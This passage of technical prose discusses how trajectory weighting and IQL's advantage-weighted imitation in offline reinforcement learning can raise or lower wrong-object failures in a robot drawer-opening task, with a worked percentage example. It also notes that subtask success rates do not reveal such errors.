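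Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, sample whole recordings in proportion to exp(return/α), then train an ordinary offline algorithm such as IQL on them. The reweighting rule, with α in place of β, gives the exact mix of outcomes in the resampled data. The method assumes that the same actions always have the same result. Otherwise, it favours recordings that got high returns by luck. If recordings start in different states, Hong and colleagues first subtract the return expected from the starting state. With cosine rewards, this correction could also remove differences due to the camera or the background.

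IQL's weighted imitation, which comes from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), uses a similar formula but applies it to single actions. It therefore compares each action only with others recorded in the same state. If the arm pulls the upper handle every time it holds it in the recordings, the policy will learn to pull, however low the reward. The important choice comes earlier, when the arm moves towards one drawer or the other.

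Suppose 100 recordings pass through that earlier state. The arm goes to the middle drawer in 40, goes to the upper drawer in 30 and stalls in 30. With the returns from the drawer example, IQL's weighting at β = 3 raises the upper drawer's share from 30 to about 37 per cent. Without the 30 stalled recordings, the upper drawer's share falls from 43 to 41 per cent. The same reward can therefore increase or reduce wrong-object failures, depending on what the arm does in the other recordings.

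Some robot policies rarely stall. In *InstructMove* (2026), when the imitation-trained policy π0.5 failed, it usually lifted the wrong object, often one with the same colour or shape as the target. For recordings from such a policy, comparing wrong-object failures with successes may be more informative than comparing those failures with the overall average.

The return of a whole recording can also mislead because IQL combines parts of different recordings. A recording that ends in a stall may still pass through a state from which another recording opens the upper drawer. IQL then assigns a high value to the earlier actions in both. Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to average over chance results, so a lucky recording has less influence than it would in a method that weights whole episodes. A policy trained in a world model can also find wrong-object behaviour that no recording contains,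 so checking the recordings cannot detect it.

Success rates alone will not reveal these errors after offline training either. *TOPReward* (2026) used a vision-language model's estimates of progress to weight imitation on six real robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. Robots trained this way completed a larger share of subtasks than those trained with plain imitation on all six tasks. That measure does not count how often the robot moved the wrong object, so a designer would have to record this separately.
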